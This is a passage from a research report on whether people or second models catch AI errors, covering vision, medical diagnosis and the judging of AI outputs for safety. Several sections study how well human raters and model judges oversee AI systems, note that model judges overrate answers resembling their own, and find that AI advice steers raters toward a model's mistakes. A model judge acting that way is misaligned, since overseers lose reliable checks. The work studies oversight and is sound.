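The newest models come closest to making the same errors as people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also shared people's errors about as much as people share each other's. The other thirty fell short of that level, with a median of 78% of it. Accuracy poorly predicted which models erred like people, and some that fell short were as accurate as the leaders. These results need some caution because a model that is right on 90% of 80 silhouettes makes only eight errors, and because in 2020 silhouettes were already the images on which better networks behaved more like people. On a harder set of images, *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ between 0.15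 and 0.45 for people and models, and still describes the differences as quite large.

Newer vision models err more like people than the networks of 2020 did, but unevenly, and most still share fewer errors with a person than another person would. Even a moderate increase in shared errors would affect the Steyvers result. If the correlation between person and machine rose from 0.33 to 0.5 and the other correlations stayed the same, a second machine would become the better partner once the first machine had about 1.17 times the person's ability, instead of 1.4. For a person who is right on 75% of images, this would lower the accuracy the first machine needs from 94% to about 85%.

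### What a low κ can hide

A low κ is weaker evidence for a human backup than it seems. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses how κ depends on the accuracies of the two channels and argues for reporting its uncertainty. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong on 5% of cases and the expert on 20%. If she misses every case the AI misses, she is useless as a backup, yet κ is only 0.35 because most of her errors are on cases the AI gets right.

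On the image sets Wolff and colleagues used, the highest κ any classifier could reach with people is 0.674, and reaching it would require an accuracy of 67%, close to the people's own. As a classifier approaches 100% accuracy, κ approaches zero because the classifier has hardly any errors left to share. They suspect κ also falls because a machine that outperforms people must be using features people do not use. Even if they are right, people won't necessarily catch the few errors the machine still makes. Anyone choosing a backup should count directly how many of the machine's errors the person gets right.

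Another limitation is that these tests show each image only briefly, while a radiologist can study a scan for minutes. Wolff and colleagues expect people with more time to make fewer and more erratic errors, as lapses of attention and slips of the hand replace failures of sight as the main cause. That would make people better backups, since there is no reason to expect a machine to fail on the same cases, but tests with short exposures cannot measure such lapses.

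### Conditions for beating both members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proposed conditions based only on whether the person, the AI and the final decision are each right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. The conditions do not depend on hidden scores or bell curves. They test for what the paper calls synergy, which is complementarity in the ordinary sense.

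Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer and the final decision always follows the person and the AI when they agree. Then only the cases where they disagree affect how the final decision compares with either one alone. It is more accurate than the AI exactly when a correct person prevails over a wrong AI more often than a wrong person prevails over a correct AI. It is more accurate than the person when the same holds with the roles reversed. Campagner and colleagues call the person's and the AI's abilities to correct each other human correction and algorithmic correction.

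In 1,000 cases, an AI with a 5% error rate is wrong on 50 and a person with a 20% error rate is wrong on 200. If their errors are independent, the person is right on 40 of the AI's 50 errors and wrong on 190 cases that the AI gets right. Even if she corrects all 40, she must wrongly overrule the AI fewer than 40 times to improve on it. If the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.3, she can correct only 14 errors and could wrongly overrule the AI on 164 cases. The correlation removes most of the errors she could correct, so she must now wrongly overrule the AI fewer than 14 times to improve on it.

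Earlier work by Peng and colleagues, cited by Campagner and colleagues, showed that rules using only the two overall accuracies generally cannot achieve synergy. Under such a rule, everyone would trust the AI every time. Synergy requires information about the individual case that shows when the less accurate member is right, which the confidence ratings provided in the image experiment. The psychologist Paul Meehl called the relevant exceptions "broken leg" cases, after a man whose broken leg upsets an otherwise good prediction that he will go to the cinema.

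The baseline version of the theory assumes that a person's errors and an AI's are independent given the correct answer. The image data contradict this assumption, and Campagner and colleagues accept that it may not hold in practice. The counting argument above does not depend on it.

Campagner and colleagues also examined seven sets of clinical data and describe a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI makes people less likely to correct it. This differs from the accuracy limit that Steyvers and colleagues found. In the image experiment, people who were much weaker than the machine had little to add, but they had not seen its answers, so those answers could not discourage them from disagreeing. In a clinic, people may hold back corrections they could have made. Campagner and colleagues also found that automation bias did not always prevent synergy, as long as the people and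 the AI still made sufficiently different errors.

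## Written medical cases: physicians who catch what language models miss

In the image experiments, people and networks chose from 16 categories. A doctor reading a patient's history chooses from tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so two doctors can both be wrong about a patient without agreeing. It therefore matters both how often a person and a model fail on the same cases and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

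Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors post cases for others to solve. Each case describes a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Physicians, more than half of them still in training, had submitted 40,762 answers, each either one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses, ranked. They combined the physicians' and models' answers afterwards, so no physician was reacting to a model's advice.

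### Combining answers written in free text

A program can't count votes unless it treats "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" as the same disease. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, solved this for groups of physicians with SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives each concept a code and lists its synonyms. Their program removes differences such as plurals and British spellings, then looks for an entry with exactly the same words. In the later study by Zöller and colleagues, this produced a code for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, Zöller and colleagues used software trained on medical text to find the entry closest in meaning. The two methods agreed 99.4% of the time where they could be compared, but those phrases were the easiest to match.

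Each diagnosis then earns points for its place in a list, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The program multiplies the points by the weight of the group member that gave the diagnosis and adds them up for each disease. Each member starts with a weight of 1 and gains more for each right answer on a training set of a fifth of the cases. The gain is larger when the others in the group are wrong. In a group of five, a member gains 0.8 for being the only one right and nothing when all five are right. Each model had its own weight, while the physicians shared one because many of them had solved only a few cases. The researchers tested the combinations on the other four fifths and repeated the procedure with different divisions of the cases.

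Suppose a model has a weight of 1 and a physician 0.7. The model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, and the physician lists only the clot. Pneumonia scores 1. The clot scores 1.2, with 0.5 from the model and 0.7 from the physician, so it comes first. If the model had not listed the clot, the clot would have scored 0.7 and come second. A physician with less weight than the model can therefore raise a diagnosis that the model ranked lower, or add one that it missed, but cannot put a missed one first without support from somebody else.

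### How much the physicians added

The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Of the cases a model missed, a single physician listed the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% and ranked it first in 20% to 26%, while a group of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65%. A single physician also left out the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

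Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and all five combined outperformed 85% of physicians on the cases those physicians had worked on. Adding one physician still improved every model and the combination of all five. Adding a model also helped physicians, and a group of physicians gained more from either of the two best models than from another physician. Even groups of medical students and models could outperform groups of physicians.

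Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to people and models making different kinds of errors, but the cases they miss differ only partly. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so if their misses had been independent of a model's, they would also have listed it in 51% of the cases the model missed. They listed it in only 30% to 38% of those cases, so some cases were evidently hard for both. The published percentages imply a correlation (φ) of about 0.3 between a physician's misses and a model's, for both the best and the worst model.

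### Why scattered wrong answers help

The errors differed much more in content. Two models that were both wrong about a case were more likely to put the same wrong diagnosis first than a physician and a model that were both wrong. φ does not measure this difference.

In a made-up example, five channels each give one diagnosis, each is right 40% of the time, and their errors are independent. The most common answer wins, with ties broken at random. If all the wrong answers to a case are different, two right answers are enough to win, and the group is right 71% of the time. If all the wrong answers are the same, the group needs three right answers and is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than one channel alone. The channels are equally accurate in both versions and fail together equally often.

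This explains why physicians with modest individual accuracy can do well as a group. In the earlier study by Kurvers and colleagues, individuals had the right diagnosis among their top three in 46% of cases, and groups of ten did in 76%. Combining models can also correct individual errors. In the 2024 paper *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy*, groups of three models had the right diagnosis among their top five in 75.3% of cases, compared with an average of 59.0% for single models. But in the data from Zöller and colleagues, all five models together were only about as good as the best single model at putting the right diagnosis first, as one would expect if they often shared a wrong first choice.

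Scattered errors also make a backup more useful when there is no voting. If a doctor and a model name different wrong diseases, their disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, and somebody can order another test. Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting a second physician only when the first physician and the models disagree or when confidence is low, which would save experts' time. This would still miss cases where the physician and the models confidently name the same wrong disease.

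### Why the gain may be smaller in practice

Zöller and colleagues call the improvement they measured a likely upper bound on what clinics could expect. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, so they may have left out both very rare diseases and the ordinary complaints that make up most clinic visits. Physicians did worse on these cases than error rates in ordinary care would suggest, which left more room for improvement.

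Physicians also wrote the answer key, but Kurvers and colleagues explain that those who write cases for this platform know the diagnosis from later follow-up. The editors' screening is a more serious problem, because they checked that every description contained enough information to support the diagnosis. A real record may lack the one finding that matters, and then the physician and the model reading it will probably both fail. The selected cases exclude such common-cause failures. On the other hand, physicians on the platform could not examine the patient, as they could in a clinic.

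The scoring may also have affected the overlap. The models always had five chances to name the disease, while a physician could stop after one, so the comparison understates what some physicians knew. But the matching may have favoured physicians. "Sleep apnea" and "obstructive sleep apnea" have different codes, so a nearly right answer can count as wrong. Physicians could choose terms from a menu as they typed, so in some of the cases where they seem to have rescued a model, they may only have worded the diagnosis better.

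The biggest reason for doubt is that the models date from 2023 and early 2024. A physician supplied the diagnosis the model had missed in about 21% of all cases for the weakest model, but only about 10% for the strongest. If a newer model missed 10% of diagnoses and physicians still supplied 30% of those, they would help in 3% of cases. Even 3% may be too high, because physicians caught a smaller share of the best model's misses than of the worst model's.

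### Physicians alongside newer models

Newer models are clearly ahead of physicians on many written cases. Brodeur and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) found that OpenAI's o1 model gave the right or nearly right diagnosis in 67% of early emergency-room cases, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians (reported in Shah, 2026, *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses*). The model used real hospital records and had only the information available to the physicians at the time (Michigan Public, 2026, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*). The medical reference service epocrates reports a much larger gap for OpenAI's o3 model, which ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of a subset.

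Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, including the technology investor Vinod Khosla, conclude in *JAMA* that AI should sometimes work without human involvement. Medical Economics reports their argument that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, and that people who try to correct its errors are likely to make the results worse. A 2024 trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, provides some evidence for this. Physicians with access to a language model scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

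But the physicians in that trial decided for themselves how to use the model's output, so the results show that people can waste good advice. They don't show that a separate judgement from a physician would have added nothing. Zöller and colleagues kept the judgements separate, but their best model missed a third of the diagnoses, so they did not test a model that was far ahead of physicians. A limited literature search found no study that repeats their pooling with models from 2025 or 2026. The best available evidence comes from studies that gave physicians and newer models the same cases for other purposes.

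*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compares eight physicians with five AI systems that questioned simulated patients in Polish, in 150 invented primary-care cases. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 57.0% of the time. The AI systems ranged from 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 82.0% for Doctorina, a commercial product built on several OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored in between.

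All five systems were wrong on eight cases, and on seven of those every physician who tried the case was wrong too. If the physicians' errors had been unrelated to the systems' errors, one would expect this on no more than three or four of the eight. The eighth case was the only one in the whole set that a physician diagnosed correctly and every system missed.

Most hospitals will not run five systems on every patient, so the comparison with a single machine matters more. Kimi K3 was right on 12 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong, or 44%. A physician with 57% accuracy would catch as many only if the φ between the physician and Doctorina were about 0.12 or lower. φ was about 0.3 in the data from Zöller and colleagues, and at that level the physician would catch about a quarter of the cases. A second, different model therefore looks like the better backup, although nobody measured the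 φ between the physicians and Doctorina directly.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this study. Doctorina's vendor largely wrote it, each physician worked through 30 cases in one session of about six hours without reference books, and the reviewers could see who had given each answer. OpenAI's o3 played both the simulated patient and the doctor inside Doctorina. Nkansah and colleagues also point out that an ambiguous answer key, or facts nobody thought to ask about, could explain some of the cases everyone missed.

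A study of skin disease gives more reason to keep physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and the passages it had retrieved from medical texts. The system used Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model. Across the 736 decisions, the physicians alone were right 70.8% of the time and the AI was right 87.5% of the time, a figure calculated from counts in the paper. The physicians' first answer was right on 48 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, and the correlation between the physicians' errors and the AI's (φ) was only about 0.15. Some of the 48 must have been lucky guesses, since each question had only a few options. A better model would also leave fewer errors to catch. With GPT-5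 instead of Llama, the same system got 93.0% on the larger set of questions from which the researchers chose the ones for this study.

Either the physician or the AI was right in 94.0% of cases (the oracle accuracy). After seeing the AI's answer, the physicians reached 82.6%, better than they had done alone but worse than the AI. They gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers they had given where the AI was wrong, and they did not adopt the AI's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where it was right and they had been wrong. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no cited passage supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting passages at random. Still, the physicians clearly had knowledge the model lacked, but they had difficulty telling when to prefer their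 own answer.

Another way to combine physicians and models is to give the model the physician's answer. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a report by the trade outlet HealthManagement, describes a comparison of resident physicians with five models, of which o1 was the most advanced. The models did better when they received the clinicians' lists of possible diagnoses, which suggests that the lists contained useful information. But a model that sees a doctor's answer may just repeat it. A later analysis examined 58 cases from the trial described in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). When the model answered second, it gave all the diagnoses on the clinician's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first.

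That figure comes from *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), which proposes that hospitals measure the overlap themselves before adopting a model. A hospital would record each clinician's unaided diagnosis, run the model on the same information and count the cases that only the clinician, only the model or both got wrong. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count of this kind for a hospital's own cases. They suggest rejecting a model if, for example, joint errors are more than 1.2 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. An audit needs many cases to show that joint errors are below that limit. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model whose errors really are independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

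The proposed threshold also seems too strict. In the example given, clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases, the model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. That overlap is 2.1 times the rate expected by chance, so the model fails the test. But the clinicians are right on 80% of the model's errors and the model is right on 84% of the clinicians' errors, which is a better second opinion than most hospitals have.

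## Judging AI outputs: human raters compared with a second model

AI developers need a steady supply of judgements about their models' outputs, both to train the models and to check them. These judgements include which of two answers is better, whether a claim is true, and whether an agent has done something unsafe. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a second language model instead. But the second model may approve the first one's mistakes because it would have made them too.

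Shi and colleagues tested human raters and AI models on the same 3,957 items from eight datasets related to AI safety. Raters' decisions included which statements about a country's customs are true, whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user preferred. In July and August 2026, 416 paid participants from the website Prolific gave 35,613 judgements, nine for each item. Three of the nine came from people working alone, and the other six from people with one of two kinds of AI help. The researchers treated the most common answer among three raters as a committee's answer. The two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the items on their own.

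### What each side corrects

Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but often on different ones.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

At least one side was right on 78.0% of items (49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5). This oracle accuracy is 12.7 points higher than Sonnet's alone.

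The committees were right on 36.7% of Sonnet's mistakes, compared with 62.5% of all cases. If the errors had been independent, the two rates would have been the same. Some of the shared errors may be correct answers marked wrong, because the researchers accepted datasets as long as at least 90% of the labels were accurate.

People did best on the robot tasks. Where the instructions spelled out the objects and actions, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted. Sonnet did better on harmless tasks, accepting 15 that the committees needlessly refused, while the committees accepted one that Sonnet refused. But all the unassisted judgements for this dataset came from only 11 people, so a few unusually careful raters could account for part of the difference.

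Some of the other corrections would not have needed a person. The questions about customs can have several true answers, but 1,141 of the 1,227 have exactly one. Sonnet often marked more than one answer as true, and the committees were right on 96 of the questions where this was a mistake. Those 96 are nearly a fifth of all the corrections the committees could offer. Telling Sonnet to prefer a single answer might have corrected many of them.

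The 12.7% figure also comes from unusually hard tasks. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks where both humans and models could contribute, so they looked for datasets on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time, and they dropped several on which models scored above 95%. If a model judges 95% of a company's outputs correctly, human raters can correct its judgment on at most the other 5%.

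### A second model as the checker

People's errors were less correlated with a model's errors than the two models' errors were with each other. The table shows what this means for someone who already uses Sonnet and wants a checker. It covers the 3,163 items that the researchers held back for testing, and Sonnet was right on 67.0% of them. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

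| Checker | Accuracy alone | φ with Sonnet | Oracle accuracy with Sonnet | Share of Sonnet's errors the checker gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 64.6% | 0.41 | 79.1% | 37% |
| Gemini | 64.9% | 0.60 | 74.9% | 24% |

People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. People and Gemini were almost equally accurate, so the difference comes entirely from which items each got wrong. On all eight datasets, people correctly answered some questions that both models missed.

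The comparison slightly favors people because it sets committees of three against a single model. Individual raters were right on 60.2% of the test set's questions about customs, compared with 71.0% for committees. The raters were also crowd workers rather than specialists, and these data don't show whether a trained auditor would correct far more of a model's errors or mostly the ones that crowd workers already catch. Shi and colleagues also don't know how many participants searched the web while answering. Anybody who consulted a chatbot would have made the human errors look more like the models' errors than they really are.

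### Three ways to measure shared errors

Two earlier papers had warned that models make the same mistakes, but neither used φ. Suppose two models answer the same ten four-option questions. Each is wrong on four, both are wrong on three, and they choose the same wrong option on two of those three. φ is then 0.58, and it would be the same whichever wrong options they chose.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. In the example this is two out of three, or 0.67. The average was 0.60 across 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm, where guessing among three wrong options would give 0.33. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 0.42, compared with 0.13 for guessing. The 0.60 on Helm is unrelated to the φ of 0.60 between Sonnet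 and Gemini, which measures how much the two models fail on the same items. Two models could fail on all the same items and still score zero on Kim and colleagues' measure if they always chose different wrong options.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two ideas in a measure called CAPA. It starts from error consistency (κ), the chance-corrected measure used for image classifiers, but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It can also use the probability that each model gives to every option. If both models are certain of their answers:

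CAPA = (share of identical answers − share expected by chance)/(1 − share expected by chance)

In the example, the models give identical answers on seven questions, five that both get right and two that both get wrong. By chance, they would both be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 3 = 5.3%, for a total of 41.3%. CAPA is therefore (0.70 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413) = 0.49. If the models had never chosen the same wrong option, CAPA would drop to 0.15, but φ would stay at 0.58.

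CAPA is a more relevant measure than φ for a backup that raises an alarm whenever it disagrees, because two different wrong answers still reveal a problem. φ is enough when only two answers are possible, such as safe or unsafe.

Shared errors also distort the scores a model gives as a judge. A judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model of its own family as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in the study favoured models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers corrected for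 accuracy.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

In both papers, more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In the regression that Kim and colleagues ran on Helm, two models of average accuracy choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time when both are wrong, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so about 74% of the time. A shared developer adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, higher accuracy adds about five points, and a shared developer or a shared base architecture adds seven or eight. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models had higher CAPA, a measure of how similar their mistakes are.

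A possible objection is that good models fail together because they fail only on the hardest questions. To test this, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When they allowed for the estimated difficulty of each question, much of the correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.)

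This does not settle the matter, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it will just look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by analysing OpenAI's models on their own. These seemed hardly correlated, but the correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that nobody can yet tell which explanation is right for Helm. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they do find groups of models that behave alike for reasons other than difficulty, and the groups mostly correspond to who made the models.

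A better test measures difficulty without using models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each answered by 100 people, and treated a question as harder if those people disagreed more. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 of these questions. Their majority vote was right on 72.0%, whereas nine judges with the same abilities but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of this shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale of difficulty. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

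Kohli translates the average φ among judges into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = number of judges/[1 + (number of judges − 1) × φ]

With nine judges and an average φ of 0.39, this gives 2.2 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, applied the same formula to 21 combinations of model and prompt and got 2.6. Kohli also reports between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, but that comparison favours people because the annotators' majority answer was treated as correct, so a mistake made by most of them could not be counted.

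Most of these studies used models that are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones on pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of pairs on average, and their errors had an average φ of 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right on 66%, with an average φ of 0.20. Adjusting for difficulty left the correlation between the leading models' errors almost unchanged. This check is weaker than Kohli's, because the difficulty estimates came from the small models, so a question that misleads only the best models would have looked easy.

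On a second set of questions, about safety, the three leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, but their φ was still 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the small models. Accuracy on the task therefore probably doesn't explain why their errors are alike. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a common reinforcement-learning method would produce the same similarity by training three small models with it. It didn't, and they leave the cause open.

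Using models from different developers does not always help. In *SynthAVE*, φ was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between using leading models from one company and from several. There is also some evidence against convergence. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense with misleading details, the weaker of the twelve models failed most alike, and Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like the others'. I would not give this result much weight, because it is based on overlap between sets of failures, which tends to be larger for models that fail often.

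### What rising correlation costs

When two channels each miss a share p of cases, the formula for joint failures simplifies, and the share of one channel's errors that the other gets right is:

(1 − p) × (1 − φ)

When one small model misjudges a pair, another gets it right 53% of the time (0.66 × 0.80). For the three leading models, the figure is 40% (0.92 × 0.44), so a second leading model is a worse backup for the first than one small model is for another. Using two leading models is still better overall, because both are wrong on about 5% of pairs, compared with about 16% for two small models.

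The φ between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. At that level, a small model would be right on more than half of a leading model's errors, which is better than a second leading model would do. But it would also object to the leading model's correct answer on about 30% of all pairs. In the data from Shi and colleagues, human raters likewise corrected many of Sonnet's errors but were wrong about many of its correct answers. The study compared people only with another model of similar ability, so it did not test whether they are a better check than a cheap, weak model. Any company would want that comparison before paying for three raters per item.

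Jo and colleagues' dispute about difficulty also matters when choosing between a person and a second model. A second model that fails on the same items as the first is a poor backup whatever the reason. But if it fails because those items are hard for everybody, a person will fail on them too, and replacing the second model with a person gains nothing. On the items that Shi and colleagues used, φ was 0.19 lower for people than for the second model, so at least part of the correlation between the two models was specific to models.

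### Help that removes corrections

Shi and colleagues also gave raters two forms of AI help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason but no indication of its confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those on which its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. The changes in the committees' accuracy are far larger when the items the model got wrong are counted separately from those it got right.

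| Form of help | Model wrong, no help | Model wrong, with help | Model right, no help | Model right, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | 76% | 84% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | 78% | 89% |

The two changes nearly cancel out. With Sonnet's help, committees were about seven points more accurate on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right, which raised their overall accuracy by 4.8 points. They were 16 points less accurate on the remaining 34.7%, which lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points.

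The published figures imply that, with help, φ between the committees and Sonnet rose from 0.39 to about 0.62 over all 3,957 items, and φ between the committees and Gemini rose from 0.41 to about 0.68. The three-person committees then shared the model's errors about as much as a second model would. The oracle accuracy with Sonnet fell from 78.0% to about 72.5%. A company tracking only its raters' accuracy would have noticed almost none of these changes.

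Showing raters several candidate answers did not protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on the dataset about deceptive messages and 16% on the one about preferred replies. They could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so its reasons for the wrong answer were probably more persuasive. The second form of help was meant to give people the uncertain parts of the task, but on the questions about customs, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions itself and in most sessions left the rater none to answer.

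In one case, the original user and all three unassisted raters preferred a reply that ended by asking about a film. Gemini's smaller questions included whether that reply contained an irrelevant reference, with "yes" already filled in, and all three assisted raters chose the other reply. Neither the raters nor Gemini could see the earlier conversation, which may have mentioned the film, so the raters were not necessarily reasoning badly.

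Raters who received help sometimes made different mistakes from one another. Three raters trying to identify a Danish film director from a chain of birth years started from different facts that Gemini had supplied and gave three different wrong names, although Gemini's final answer was right. On a small dataset about when to treat groups of people differently, both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

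The comparison cannot prove that the help caused the losses, because each condition was a separate study with no record of random assignment. The researchers also corrected two faults in the data. Early on, some questions had about seven unassisted raters and only three assisted ones, which made working alone look better. Then their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers about customs because people had typed them in an unexpected format, which made help look better. "Model wrong" refers to the answer the model gave on its own. On two datasets, that model could search the web but the version that helped the raters could not, so the advice was sometimes worse than the answer used for comparison.

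Still, the losses were large and appeared under both methods. They also fit the skin-disease study, in which physicians abandoned some of their correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Shi and colleagues did not test whether raters would go on making such errors after the help stopped.

They suggest two remedies. One is to show raters evidence without a verdict, which led people to rely on the AI more appropriately in the earlier Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. The other is to have raters commit to an answer before they see any advice. Both seem sensible, and the second would at least record what people thought on their own.

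### Why choosing between the answers gained so little

If the human and AI judgements stay separate, somebody still has to choose between them. Suppose a company uses Sonnet's answer by default and a rule switches to the committee's answer on some items. Let a be the share of the useful corrections that the rule picks up, and b the share of Sonnet's correct answers that it wrongly replaces, counting only items where the committee is wrong. The change in accuracy, in percentage points, is:

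12.7a − 15.5b

A rule that switches at random makes equal shares of the possible corrections and the possible mistakes, and this makes the results worse overall. A rule that makes 60% of the possible corrections and 30% of the possible mistakes gains about three points. To at least break even, a rule's share of the possible mistakes must be no more than about 0.82 times its share of the possible corrections.

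Shi and colleagues tested 260 setups, each combining a dataset, a pairing of people with a model, a confidence measure and a method of adjusting that measure. Even when they picked the best rule for each setup after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Over all the test items, combining Sonnet with unassisted committees gained about one of the twelve points available.

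The rules mostly relied on confidence, which was a poor guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the human raters, agreement was higher on the right answer 64% of the time. Statistical adjustment can make answers with a stated confidence of 80% right 80% of the time on average, but it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The rules also have to pick the right side when Sonnet and the human raters disagree, and both may be unsure on a hard question.

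Confidence is least useful where the model is consistently wrong. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 unsafe robot tasks that the committees had judged correctly, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer because it favoured the model in a tie. One rule for Gemini always chose the model, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. The researchers also asked a language model to decide, from the question alone, whether a person or an AI should answer. They gave it guidelines based on patterns from an earlier study of other tasks, but it did no better on average than always using the AI. On the three datasets about unsafe actions, deception and sabotage, about 59% of the available corrections were missed by both this method and one based on consistency. On the other five, only 3% to 4% were missed by both, largely because the language model caught many corrections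 that the consistency method missed.

A company with a more reliable check, such as an expert with more time or a test it can run, can use it whenever the two answers conflict instead of choosing between them. When committees checked Sonnet, exactly one side was right on about 27% of the test items, and Sonnet was wrong on 45% of those. When Gemini was the checker, the figures were 18% and 44%. Disagreements with the committees were therefore about as likely to reveal a Sonnet error as disagreements with Gemini, but they were more frequent and revealed about 50% more errors in total. Sonnet and the committee were both wrong on 21% of the test items, and comparing their answers would have exposed those errors only where the wrong answers differed.

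## Radiologists with an AI adviser: different information that goes unused

The previous section covered rules for choosing between a human judgement and an AI judgement after both were final. In hospitals the expert usually makes this choice herself, after seeing the AI's advice. She has an advantage over a rule because she often has information about the patient that the AI lacks. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray normally has the patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, while many programs that read X-rays receive only the image.

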